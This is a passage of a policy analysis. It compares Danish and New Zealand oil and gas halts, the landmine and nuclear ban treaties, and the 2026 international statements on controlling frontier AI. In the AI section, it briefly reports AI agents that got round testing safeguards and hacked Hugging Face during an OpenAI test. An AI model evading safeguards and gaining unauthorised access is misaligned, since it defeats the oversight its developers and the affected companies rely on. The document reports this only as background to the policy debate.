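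The council still recommended cancelling the round, partly because it would send a strong international signal. The climate minister, Dan Jørgensen, likewise argued in the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020) that a small country could make a real difference to global emissions only by setting an example. Denmark's policy therefore depended on other producers' reactions even more than Colombia's did. Norway, which extracts nearly forty times as much oil and gas as Denmark did in 2020, has kept awarding licences every year.

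### The licences that run out in 2042

The agreement has outlasted two general elections. By Danish convention, all parties to such a deal must consent to any change. The Liberals, the main opposition party in 2020, had signed it, so they were bound by it when they entered government two years later.

An early test came when the oil company BlueNord applied to explore and produce in the Elly-Luke gas field. The government opened a mini tender round and dropped it after BlueNord withdrew, according to EnergyWatch's *Danish North Sea Agreement continues unchanged after dropped tender round*. Lars Aagaard, then climate minister, asked the parties whether they still considered themselves part of the agreement, and all did. Three, including the Conservatives, wanted the government to stop all new gas exploration.

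A bigger test began in February 2026, when the Danish government invited North Sea producers to explore extending their licences beyond 2042, saying Europe needed to supply more of its own energy. Argus Media noted that any extension had to fit the 2020 agreement, which allows extraction until 2050. Samira Nawa, then climate spokesperson for the Social Liberals, called the idea "completely unacceptable". After the March election she became climate minister in a four-party coalition. B.T.'s *"Den grønneste regering" er åben for mere gas fra Nordsøen* (2026) reports that by July she was considering an extension.

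This decision involves more money than the 2020 agreement. Nordsøfonden, the fund that holds the state's share in the licences, calculates that an extension could bring in an extra DKK 26 to 48 billion, as reported in B.T.'s *Nordsøfonden ser milliardgevinst ved længere olie- og gaslicenser* (2026). That is roughly two to four times the official cost of ending the rounds. In 2020 the parties gave up mainly undiscovered fields and left open whether companies could keep extracting from known fields in the 2040s.

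Nawa disputes the size of the gain and has argued that the state could even lose money, because it would have to pay for emissions cuts elsewhere to compensate. Her ministry estimates that an extension would add almost six million tonnes of emissions, while TotalEnergies (formerly Total) estimates 1.4 or 2.1 million, depending on the scenario. The company assumes that one large field will close in 2040 and that it will take measures to reduce emissions, though it is not obliged to do so.

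Danish campaigners think the delay is already weakening their country's influence. At COP31 Nawa presented Denmark's plan for phasing out fossil fuels, hoping to inspire other countries. John Nordbo, climate adviser at the aid organisation Care, responded that Denmark was undermining its chance to lead by example by not ruling out an extension, according to B.T.'s *Danmark får kritik for at undergrave position som foregangsland* (2026). A week later TotalEnergies withdrew a separate application to extract from the Tyra Nord field, after officials had spent more than two years processing it. Nawa told parliament that the company would have to explain why, B.T.'s *Minister* (2026) reported. The government has still not decided on the licences.

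### New Zealand's ban and the estimates of its cost

In April 2018 Jacinda Ardern's government announced that it would grant no new offshore exploration permits. Parliament passed the ban that November, leaving open only onshore Taranaki, part of the region on the west coast of the North Island where the country produces all its oil and gas. Companies kept their existing permits, including 22 for offshore exploration, some of which ran to 2030.

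Officials at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment estimated that the ban would cost the state about NZ$7.9 billion in lost royalties and taxes by 2050. The industry's association commissioned its own study from the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which put the cost at NZ$28 billion.

Much of the gap comes from what each figure measures. The institute estimated lost GDP, which includes wages, profits and suppliers' income, while the state collects only part of that. Danish officials, who published both measures for their own halt, expected it to reduce GDP by DKK 1.25 to 2.25 billion a year from 2028 to 2050. The total of DKK 29 to 52 billion is two to four times the revenue they expected to lose. The New Zealand industry's figure is about three and a half times the ministry's, so the two sides may have disagreed less than their figures suggest.

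The ministry's own range was far wider, from little more than NZ$1 billion to more than NZ$20 billion. Most of the cost depended on discoveries that companies might have made, and a single large gas field would have changed the total.

### Whether the ban caused the gas shortage

New Zealand's gas output has dropped by about a third since 2018. In August 2024, when low lake levels also cut hydroelectric output, wholesale electricity prices soared. The parties that had opposed the ban, by then in government, blamed the ban, as did the industry. In Energy Resources Aotearoa's *Energy Sector* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Carnegie, said the ban had done "lasting damage" that all New Zealanders were now feeling.

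The ban probably didn't cause much of the present gas shortage, because new fields take years to develop. Pohokura, the country's largest gas producer when the ban began, took about six years to go from discovery to production. Kupe, another offshore field, took more than twenty. A company that received a permit in 2019 would first have had to find gas, and even at Pohokura's pace it would probably not have been selling any by 2024.

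Companies could also keep exploring under permits they already held. The Austrian company OMV drilled a deepwater well off the South Island in early 2020 and found nothing worth developing.

The reserve figures support the same conclusion. *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the country's proven and probable gas reserves fell by 23% in a year, to 731 petajoules at the start of 2026. The drop of nearly 220 petajoules is about twice what the country now produces annually, so production explains only about half of it. Most of the rest must reflect lower estimates for fields that companies had already found, as in Colombia.

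The ban could still have reduced supply by discouraging investment in existing fields, as Colombia's halt may have done. Hulbert and Seo, in *Interactive*, describe companies giving up acreage and leaving New Zealand, but they attribute the decline to the 2014 oil price crash and Covid-19 as well as to the ban. Nobody appears to have separated the three effects. The ban probably contributed modestly to the shortage and would have contributed more in the 2030s.

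### The repeal and the companies that came back

Christopher Luxon's coalition repealed the ban in August 2025. The new law also changed the purpose of the Crown Minerals Act from "manage" to "promote" mining and exploration, and it lets ministers decide which former permit holders must pay to dismantle old installations, according to MBIE's *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025*. In the same year's budget, the government set aside NZ$200 million to take stakes in new gas fields, evidently because it doubted that lifting the ban would be enough to attract investors.

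By July 2026 officials had accepted six applications for prospecting or exploration permits, according to the New Zealand Government's *New entrant seeks to expand exploration portfolio* (2026). Later that month the government granted the first new offshore permit since the repeal, to EnZed Energy, an Australian explorer. The permit covers 546 square kilometres near Kupe and lasts 12 years. EnZed will start by studying existing seismic data and has not committed to drilling a well.

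Two other applications are moving forward. Officials began reviewing one in August, according to Debbarma's *Monumental Energy’s Tirua Point permit accepted for review* (2026). Offshore Engineer reported in *Sunda Energy Gains Exclusive Status for New Zealand Offshore Permit Bid* (2026) that Sunda Energy had gained exclusive status for the second in October. Sunda wants an area that other companies have already explored and that contains an undeveloped gas discovery. These are small companies taking cautious first steps, which suggests that the ban had not been holding back a rush of investment.

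Political risk may also be keeping larger companies away. New Zealand holds an election every three years, so EnZed's permit will probably span four elections, any of which could bring back a government that opposes exploration. The 2026 election has at least postponed that risk. The three parties that repealed the ban won 65 of the 130 seats, and MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, saw no path for the left to form a government.

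### The three halts compared

The table compares both countries with Colombia. The output and revenue figures for New Zealand are rough. The reserve figures use different definitions, so they give only a loose idea of how much each country had left. Colombia's figure covers proven reserves, New Zealand's also includes probable ones, and Denmark's is the output officials expected by 2050. If 151 million barrels was at most 15% of that output, Denmark's total was at least one billion barrels.

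| | Denmark | New Zealand | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas output when the halt began (barrels of oil equivalent a day) | 104,000 | about 100,000 | about 950,000 |
| Remaining reserves | at least 1 billion barrels of oil equivalent | about 2,000 petajoules of gas, or 12 years' output | 2 billion barrels of oil and 3,164 billion cubic feet of gas, or about 8 years' output |
| Share of public revenue | about 0.5% | under 1% | about 10%, including coal |
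| Legal form | Agreement between parties | Act of parliament | None |
| Party support | Six parties of the left and right | The three parties then in power | The president and his allies |
| Years in force | 6 so far | Nearly 7 | 4 |

The table gives little support to the idea that halts last when the fields are nearly empty because there is little left to give up. Denmark had a lot of oil and gas left relative to its output, although output in 2020 was unusually low because Tyra, its main gas field, was closed for rebuilding. Colombia had the fewest years of reserves, at least by these mismatched measures, and its halt was the shortest.

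Low cost explains more than depletion does. The official Danish estimate of lost GDP is 0.05% to 0.1% a year. The New Zealand industry's estimate works out at about 0.3%, and the rough estimate for Colombia was 0.2% once the missing fields would have been producing. Denmark's halt, the cheapest of the three, is the only one that survives. But New Zealand's ban also cost the state little compared with its total revenue, and it was still repealed. Denmark's halt would have to last until late 2027 to match the length of New Zealand's ban.

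A halt can become harder to defend as existing fields run down. New Zealand uses all the gas it produces and had no terminal for importing more, so falling output affected factories and households. Opponents could then blame the ban, whether or not it was responsible. Colombia had a similar problem when gas bills rose. Denmark exports much of its gas, since the Tyra field alone produces twice what the country uses, and pipelines connect it to its neighbours. Cancelling a licensing round is therefore unlikely to have a noticeable effect on Danish heating bills.

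Cross-party support also mattered, though it is not a separate explanation. New Zealand's National Party opposed the ban from the start and promised to repeal it. New Zealand First voted for the ban as part of Ardern's coalition and for the repeal as part of Luxon's. In Denmark, the Liberals and Conservatives could sign because the deal required so little of the industry and gave it stable rules. If the government had tried to close working fields, they would probably have refused. Downs and colleagues likewise argued that states comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them.

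This limits what other producers can learn from Denmark. Its agreement is good evidence that a rich democracy can keep a modest restriction through changes of government, which Colombia could not show. It is much weaker evidence that Danish leaders would accept a serious loss for the climate, because a government unwilling to do so might also have cancelled a licensing round with one applicant left. Norway, whose state relies heavily on oil and gas revenue, has little reason to treat Denmark's choice as a guide.

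Refusing to extend the licences beyond 2042 would show Norway more clearly that Denmark is willing to make sacrifices if Nordsøfonden's figures are right, because Denmark would be giving up tens of billions of kroner from known fields. If Nawa is right that an extension could cost the state money, a refusal would be easier to defend at home but less convincing as a sacrifice.

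## Landmines and nuclear weapons: bans adopted without the main possessors

Colombia, Denmark and New Zealand each gave up something of their own and hoped that larger producers would follow. The governments behind the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2017 nuclear weapons treaty instead wrote their bans knowing that the states with the most weapons would stay out, and hoped to change those states' conduct anyway. The fossil fuel treaty campaign cites both as precedents. The landmine ban had considerable success until Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the nuclear ban has so far changed very little in the countries that have nuclear weapons.

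### What members of the landmine treaty gave up

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on or touches them, often years after the war has ended. The Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, but allows mines that target vehicles. Canada launched the negotiations after consensus-based talks failed to produce a ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

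Most members of the mine ban treaty had stockpiles of mines to destroy. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearbook of the international campaign against landmines and cluster munitions, counts 94 members that have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines. Another 67 never had any, apart from some for training. Of the 51 states known to have made antipersonnel mines, 36 joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Italy and South Africa. A comparable share for the fossil fuel treaty bloc would be seven in ten of the world's oil-producing countries.

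Many of these states gave up little. Belgium outlawed the mines in 1995, before the treaty existed, and most of western Europe no longer expected an invasion. By Downs and colleagues' measure of depth, the treaty probably required little of them. Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, had more to lose. It joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

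### Production, trade and stockpiles outside the treaty

By 2025, 12 states outside the Mine Ban Treaty still made antipersonnel mines or had not ruled out making them. ICBL-CMC thinks only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea were actively producing or developing them. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States also never joined the treaty but had stopped production.

Singapore remains on the list of 12, although its only known producer, Singapore Technologies Engineering, said in 2015 that it had left the mine business. Norway's sovereign wealth fund had excluded the company in 2002 because of its mines. It is unclear how much the exclusion mattered, but the company was large, mines were a small part of its business, and it wanted customers and investors abroad, so it had little reason to keep making them.

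The change in trade was more striking. From its first report in 1999 until late 2024, the Monitor never conclusively documented one state transferring antipersonnel mines to another. At least nine states outside the treaty, including China, India, Russia and the United States, declared formal moratoriums on exports. ICBL-CMC attributes the decline to the ban movement and the stigma the treaty created. The treaty cannot have started the decline, because the United States stopped exporting in 1992 and the trade had largely ended by the mid-1990s. But it probably helped keep the trade from recovering, since most potential buyers had now promised not to buy mines.

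The fall in estimated stockpiles is a misleading measure of how many mines have been destroyed. The Monitor estimated in 1999 that states outside the treaty held about 160 million antipersonnel mines, and it now estimates that they may hold fewer than 50 million. It originally attributed 110 million of the mines to China. In 2014 China said it had fewer than five million, and the Monitor adopted that figure, while noting some doubt about how China had counted. This revision alone could account for about 105 million of the apparent drop of 110 million. States outside the treaty have certainly destroyed some mines, including obsolete ones they would have scrapped anyway, but nobody knows how many.

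Landmine use never stopped. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the Monitor began. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and there is recent evidence that Iran and North Korea have used them too. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. According to figures in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), half of the victims were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty.

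### American policy after 1997

The United States is the most important case for judging whether a treaty can influence a great power that has not joined it. Its official policy has changed with almost every president.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The United States halts exports and later extends the halt several times |
| 1997 | Bill Clinton declines to sign the treaty after failing to win exceptions, chiefly for Korea |
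| 2004 | George W. Bush drops the aim of joining, but gives up mines that do not disarm themselves |
| 2014 | Barack Obama ends production and limits use to the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Donald Trump lifts Obama's limits |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores them |
| 2024 | Biden sends antipersonnel mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump's defence department begins removing the limits again |

American practice on landmines changed much less than American policy. The United States has not laid antipersonnel mines on any significant scale since the 1991 Gulf War, and it made no new ones for decades. Bush's policy allowed American troops to use self-destructing mines in Iraq and Afghanistan, but they hardly used any.

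There are two obvious explanations. American forces had air power, sensors and precision weapons, and were mostly trying to control territory full of civilians, so mines were of little use to them. They were also fighting beside British, Canadian and other troops whose governments had joined the treaty, which barred those troops from helping to lay mines. Italy, Norway and Spain had the United States remove mines it stored on their soil. Germany, Japan and Britain read the treaty more narrowly, arguing that American stocks on their territory were not under their control.

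The United States broke this pattern when it sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Biden announced the first shipment on 20 November 2024, five days before the treaty's members opened a review conference in Cambodia, and a second followed on 2 December. Ukraine was a member and had promised never to acquire such mines. At least 29 countries and the European Union expressed concern, but the United States does not seem to have faced any other consequences.

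### Bower's case for treaties without great powers

In *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argued that treaties can change what powerful states do without legally binding them. His two main cases were the landmine treaty and the International Criminal Court, both of which the United States, Russia and China declined to join.

His explanation is that great powers already belong to an international society and want its other members to see their conduct as legitimate. A new treaty becomes part of that society's expectations. Once most states treat a weapon as unlawful, a government outside the treaty has to explain why it still needs the weapon. It may limit the weapon's use, promise to give it up later or claim a narrow exception, and each response makes the weapon look less normal. On this view, researchers should study how governments outside the treaty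 justify themselves as well as what they do.

American policy fits this argument quite well. Clinton and Obama defended mines mainly as a special need in Korea. Biden's 2022 policy borrowed the treaty's terms, promising that outside Korea the United States would "not assist, encourage, or induce anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits. There are traces of the same pressure in Iran and Russia. Iran says it stopped exporting mines in 1997, but there is evidence that it continued, and its defence ministry's export agency was still advertising two types in 2025. A government has no reason to make such a claim unless it expects exports to attract criticism. When Russian engineers presented a new mine in 2015, they said its sensor could tell soldiers from civilians.

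But the Russian and Iranian examples also show that a state can offer a justification while giving up little. Russia went on to use that mine in Ukraine. Bower published his book when the states that had given up mines seemed unlikely to need them soon, so he could not test whether they would keep to the norm in greater danger. The American record has a similar weakness as evidence, because the United States mostly gave up mines in wars where it had better weapons. The treaty probably made American officials more reluctant to use mines, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the mines' low military value.

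### The withdrawals of 2025

No state left the treaty for more than 25 years. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their own forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced a plan to withdraw on 1 April. He said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changing security environment.

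The three Baltic states gave formal notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Under the treaty, each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states had left by the end of 2025 and Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026.

The withdrawals met little opposition at home. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and Poland's lower house did so by 413 to 15. Finland, Lithuania and Poland said they would start making antipersonnel mines, and Estonia and Latvia said they would acquire new stocks.

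Some of the armies concerned had recently advised against leaving. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces concluded that the country should stay in the treaty. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that other weapons did the same job better, that mines were not effective against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would require many people. Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could achieve its military objectives without leaving. The Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not regard the mines as critical and had adapted to doing without them.

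The war in Ukraine is therefore only part of the explanation. Russian minefields had slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023, and the Latvian and Estonian commanders knew this when they gave their advice. The biggest change between December 2024 and March 2025 was in Washington, where the new Trump administration had given European governments reason to doubt American protection. Governments that feel less protected may want every weapon they can get, even a mediocre one, and to show voters and Russia that they are serious about defence. The perceived disadvantages of treaty membership grew more than the measured military value of mines.

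Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty and was among at least 22 members that criticised the withdrawals. The African members did so as a group. More than 100 Nobel laureates signed a statement of concern, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, later urged the five to rejoin, as Arab News' *At least 58 states, territories contaminated by mines* reported. But ICBL-CMC called the public reaction of other members "relatively muted". None appears to have imposed a penalty, perhaps because the most likely critics were mostly military allies of the states that left.

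Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the treaty does not allow either. Ukraine still had about 3.4 million mines that it should have destroyed by 2010. In its official reports it denies producing any, but Ukrainian groups on social media have raised money to make them with 3D printers.

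After Lebanon joined and five states left, the treaty had 162 members in November 2026, only four fewer than a year earlier. But two of those that left, Finland and Poland, were among the 36 former producers. Both had gone further than most members by giving up weapons they might have wanted. Their record as members was good while they felt safe, but Downs and colleagues would say it was little evidence of what they would do under pressure.

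### A nuclear ban without nuclear-armed members

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it came into force in 2021. By its first review conference, in November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories that had not ratified it, according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). These 101 states are a majority of the world's countries.

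Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine nuclear-armed states as absent from the treaty: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The countries that rely on American nuclear protection have also stayed out, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and all of NATO.

Joining the nuclear ban requires little new from most parties, because almost all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Two parties once had nuclear weapons on their territory. South Africa built a small arsenal and dismantled it, and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet weapons it had inherited back to Russia. Both had finished by 1995, more than two decades before the ban, so the ban did not cause them to disarm.

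The review conference ended on 4 December 2026. Its declaration rejected what it called the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and urged all other states to join, as Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported. The parties also took nine decisions by consensus. The most practical set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but the parties postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Helping victims is one of the few things the parties can do without the nuclear powers, and one of the few that would cost them money.

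### Investors

Supporters of the treaty hoped that it would make nuclear weapons harder to finance. In one encouraging case, the Dutch civil service pension fund ABP said in January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. It cited changes in society, including at the international level. But other funds acted without a treaty. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, began excluding makers of nuclear weapon components in 2006.

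The Dutch peace group PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) counted 287 financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapon producers in their report of early 2024, and 260 a year later. Over the same period, the value of the shares and bonds these institutions held rose from about $477 billion to about $514 billion. This suggests that the companies had no trouble finding new investors when others sold, though it does not show that investors were buying more, because some of the rise reflects higher share prices.

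Even a wider boycott might not affect nuclear weapons much. Companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman build missiles under government contracts, and governments can pay them more if the companies' borrowing costs rise. In Russia, China and North Korea, the state owns the producers. Investors have more influence over a company like Singapore Technologies Engineering, which could stop making landmines and lose very little business.

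### Allied governments and public opinion

America's allies would have to change their policies to join the nuclear ban treaty, so their behaviour tests its influence better than that of its existing parties. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the 2017 negotiations. A citizens' petition had led parliament to press the government to attend, and the government then cast the only vote against the treaty. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to the first meeting of the parties in 2022. The Netherlands skipped the second, in 2023, and the other three skipped the third, in March 2025. These governments' interest seems to have faded as Russia became more threatening, much as support for the landmine treaty did in states near Russia's border.

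Australia has been more willing to observe. The deputy speaker of its lower house was due to attend the 2026 conference as an observer, according to the newsletter of the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki. Japan's debate has moved the other way. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, Kawasaki (2026) describes calls to loosen the country's long-standing principles against nuclear weapons so that the United States could bring them into Japan, and links these calls to a new American nuclear cruise missile that might be deployed in East Asia.

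The Japanese government has kept its position despite strong public support for the treaty. In a survey experiment published in 2020, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog asked 1,333 people in Japan whether the country should join. About 75% were in favour and 18% against. Opposition stayed below a majority even among participants who first read arguments against joining or learned that other people disapproved of the treaty. These messages could still have changed many minds, because opposition would have had to rise by more than 32 percentage points to reach a majority.

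In 2022 the same researchers published a similar experiment with 1,219 American adults. Most participants also favoured disarmament at the start, but some messages against the treaty lowered support for it. With samples of this size divided among several groups, effects of a few points would be hard to tell from chance.

Both experiments tested whether arguments against the treaty could reduce support for it, not whether the treaty had made people more opposed to nuclear weapons. Testing that would require comparing people who had heard about the treaty with similar people who had not. Japanese opinion was strongly against nuclear weapons long before the treaty was adopted in 2017. And since support from three-quarters of the public did not persuade Japan's government to join, a change in opinion elsewhere might not have much effect on policy either.

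### The nuclear powers' reply

On the day the nuclear ban treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they did not intend ever to join it and that their legal obligations would not change. They called the ban incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which they said had helped keep the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. They also rejected in advance any claim that the treaty could contribute to customary international law, which can bind states that have not signed a treaty.

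They are largely right about the law, since a new custom usually doesn't bind a state that has persistently objected to it. Events since 2017 mostly support them on the practical question too. The world had about 15,000 nuclear warheads in 2017 and has a little over 12,000 now, but the number fell mainly because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. According to the UN report, the total is likely to start growing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving those weapons without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

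The nuclear powers' behaviour gives some reason to think they expected the ban to have an effect. In 2016 the United States urged its NATO allies to vote against starting negotiations, warning that a ban could make it harder for them to take part in nuclear planning. In 2020 it wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and encouraged them to withdraw. However, US officials seem to have worried mainly that allies might join, and so far none has.

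### Why the landmine ban achieved more

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Current parties | 162 | 75 |
| Parties that once made the weapon | 34 | South Africa |
| Weapons destroyed under the treaty | More than 55 million | None |
| Value to the main possessors | Useful but limited | Central to their defence |
| Substitutes | Vehicle mines, artillery, sensors, drones | None that the possessors accept |
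| What outsiders could withhold | Export markets, bases, some investment | Bases for some American weapons, some investment |
| Parties that have left | Five, and Ukraine claims a suspension | None |

Military value probably explains most of the difference. An army without antipersonnel mines can cover the same ground with other weapons, though perhaps at greater expense. Governments with nuclear weapons believe the weapons protect them from invasion or nuclear attack, and they know of no substitute. The withdrawals of 2025 support this explanation, because the five states left the landmine treaty when they felt in more danger, though its rules and reputation had hardly changed.

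It also mattered that mine producers joined the ban. When Britain, France and Germany destroyed their mines, they removed suppliers from the market and showed other governments that a capable modern army thought it could manage without the weapon. A country with no mines cannot send that signal, because it gives nothing up. Only a nuclear-armed state could give similar evidence about nuclear weapons. South Africa did, but it dismantled its arsenal while it was making peace with its neighbours and ending apartheid, and other nuclear powers have not seen themselves in its position.

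Members of the landmine treaty controlled several things that states outside it wanted. They had bought mines, they had territory where the United States stored them, and they supplied troops for American-led wars. None of this could force a great power to give up mines, but it made keeping them less convenient, and a state may give up a weapon of limited value over a small inconvenience.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty have less leverage over the nuclear powers. Kazakhstan, which mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium, and Namibia, another large producer, are both members. But they sell their uranium for power stations, and the older nuclear powers made enough weapons material during the Cold War to last for decades. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, which have not joined, have more direct influence because they host American nuclear bombs on their bases. If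 one of them joined, it would have to have the bombs removed.

A country that refuses American nuclear weapons can lose American protection. In the 1980s New Zealand closed its ports to ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons, and the United States suspended its security guarantee in response. New Zealand kept the policy, later wrote it into law and eventually repaired the relationship, but it was a long way from any likely enemy. The five countries that host American nuclear bombs are much closer to Russia, and their governments have shown no sign of wanting to take the same risk.

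## AI statements of 2026 and the states that signed them

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway and Finland published a joint appeal for control of the most capable AI models. None of the signatories clearly hosts a frontier lab, much as the states behind the nuclear weapons ban have no nuclear weapons. They asked for tests, common standards and perhaps a new international institution, but not for a ban.

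The original text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories. They come from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. Eight of the countries are in the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

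Other leaders could still add their names, but it is unclear how many did. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) counted 21 countries a day later, and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against AI risks, counted 22 in Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). These figures may include later signatories, but 22 is also the number of original signatories, and 21 is that number without the Commission, so the counts may just be imprecise. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

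The leaders' call mentions AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. This refers to an incident that summer, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, during a test that OpenAI ran.

### What the signatories asked for and what it costs them

The leaders made one request of companies, one of governments and regional organisations, and one of the UN's member states. The table splits the request to governments in two because its parts would require giving up different things.

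| Request | Addressed to | What a signatory state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Companies | Nothing, unless it makes the tests compulsory at home |
| Common standards and shared reports of serious incidents | Governments and regional organisations | Some freedom to write its own rules, and some secrecy |
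| Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region | Governments and regional organisations | Money, if it is one of the richer signatories |
| Exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | UN member states | Diplomats' time now, and perhaps dues and inspections later |

The demand for mandatory testing is the strongest of these, but it is odd to address it to companies, because only a government can make tests mandatory. The signatories could require tests for any model sold in their markets, but they did not promise to.

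The eight EU members among them already require something similar. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has obliged developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For these members, signing the call mostly meant asking other countries to do the same, and by Downs and colleagues' measure of depth it requires almost nothing new of them. Passing the Act was a more serious step, because it put duties on European developers as well as American ones.

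Sharing incident reports could embarrass a government if, for example, it had to disclose that an AI agent had broken into one of its ministries. But the call lets each government decide what counts as serious and whom to tell, so it can avoid most of the embarrassment.

The proposed institution could eventually matter most, especially if inspectors could verify what developers were training. The leaders asked UN members only to "explore" creating it. They named no capability threshold and did not say what states should do after meeting to discuss a model that crossed one.

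The call does not propose a halt, and it mentions pace only to warn that development could outpace the ability to manage its risks. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, came closest to suggesting a limit on speed when he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

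Others had asked for more. In July, over 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development if the risks outpaced human oversight, according to Hsiao's *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (2026). More than 60 civil society groups and experts went further, calling for a global moratorium (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's speeches at the UN but listed measures governments could take at once, including licensing, criminal liability for executives, a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

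Governments with no frontier lab did not ask for a brake, even though people who build frontier models did. Norway and Finland may have wanted many signatories, and calling for a halt would probably have put some off. Germany, Singapore and the Emirates want their economies to use more AI. The governments could also have thought a halt premature or simply disagreed with it.

The signatories may still be sincere. A country with no frontier lab is exposed to other countries' models and has little say in how companies build them, so it has good reason to want someone to test them. Tuvalu is in a similar position on climate change. But signing required so little that other states can learn almost nothing from it about how much any of these governments would sacrifice.

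The call may matter more for the few signatories with ambitions in AI. The Emirates' state-backed Technology Innovation Institute trains its own models, and Canada is home to Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. If either country later hosted a frontier lab and let it release a model without outside evaluation, critics could quote the call against the government. The call would constrain that government only weakly, as the fossil fuel treaty might constrain a member with undrilled oil.

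### The Kyoto Vision

Two weeks later, four of the signatories endorsed an American document with a very different tone. On 4 October the White House announced that the United States and 16 other countries had backed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at a forum in Japan. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the 16. According to the White House, the participating ministers wanted to use "super intelligence" to speed up discovery and run experiments autonomously on a large scale. They pledged to give researchers more access to it and to the data and computing power they need.

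The Kyoto Vision promotes AI in science, and the four governments did not endorse a plan to build superintelligence in the sense usual in debates about AI safety, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The administration was using the term as another name for AI. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If the term had carried its usual meaning, the four governments would have asked for control in September and for something close to its opposite in October.

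The two documents are compatible, because a government can want its laboratories to use more AI and still want developers to test their models first. The September call lists scientific progress among AI's benefits and warns against widening the gap between countries in access to those benefits.

The Kyoto Vision also doesn't commit its signatories to anything specific. Curry's *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (2026) describes it as a one-page text that supports new ways of funding research, careful use of AI and help for young scientists. Curry was more worried about the longer American policy paper behind it.

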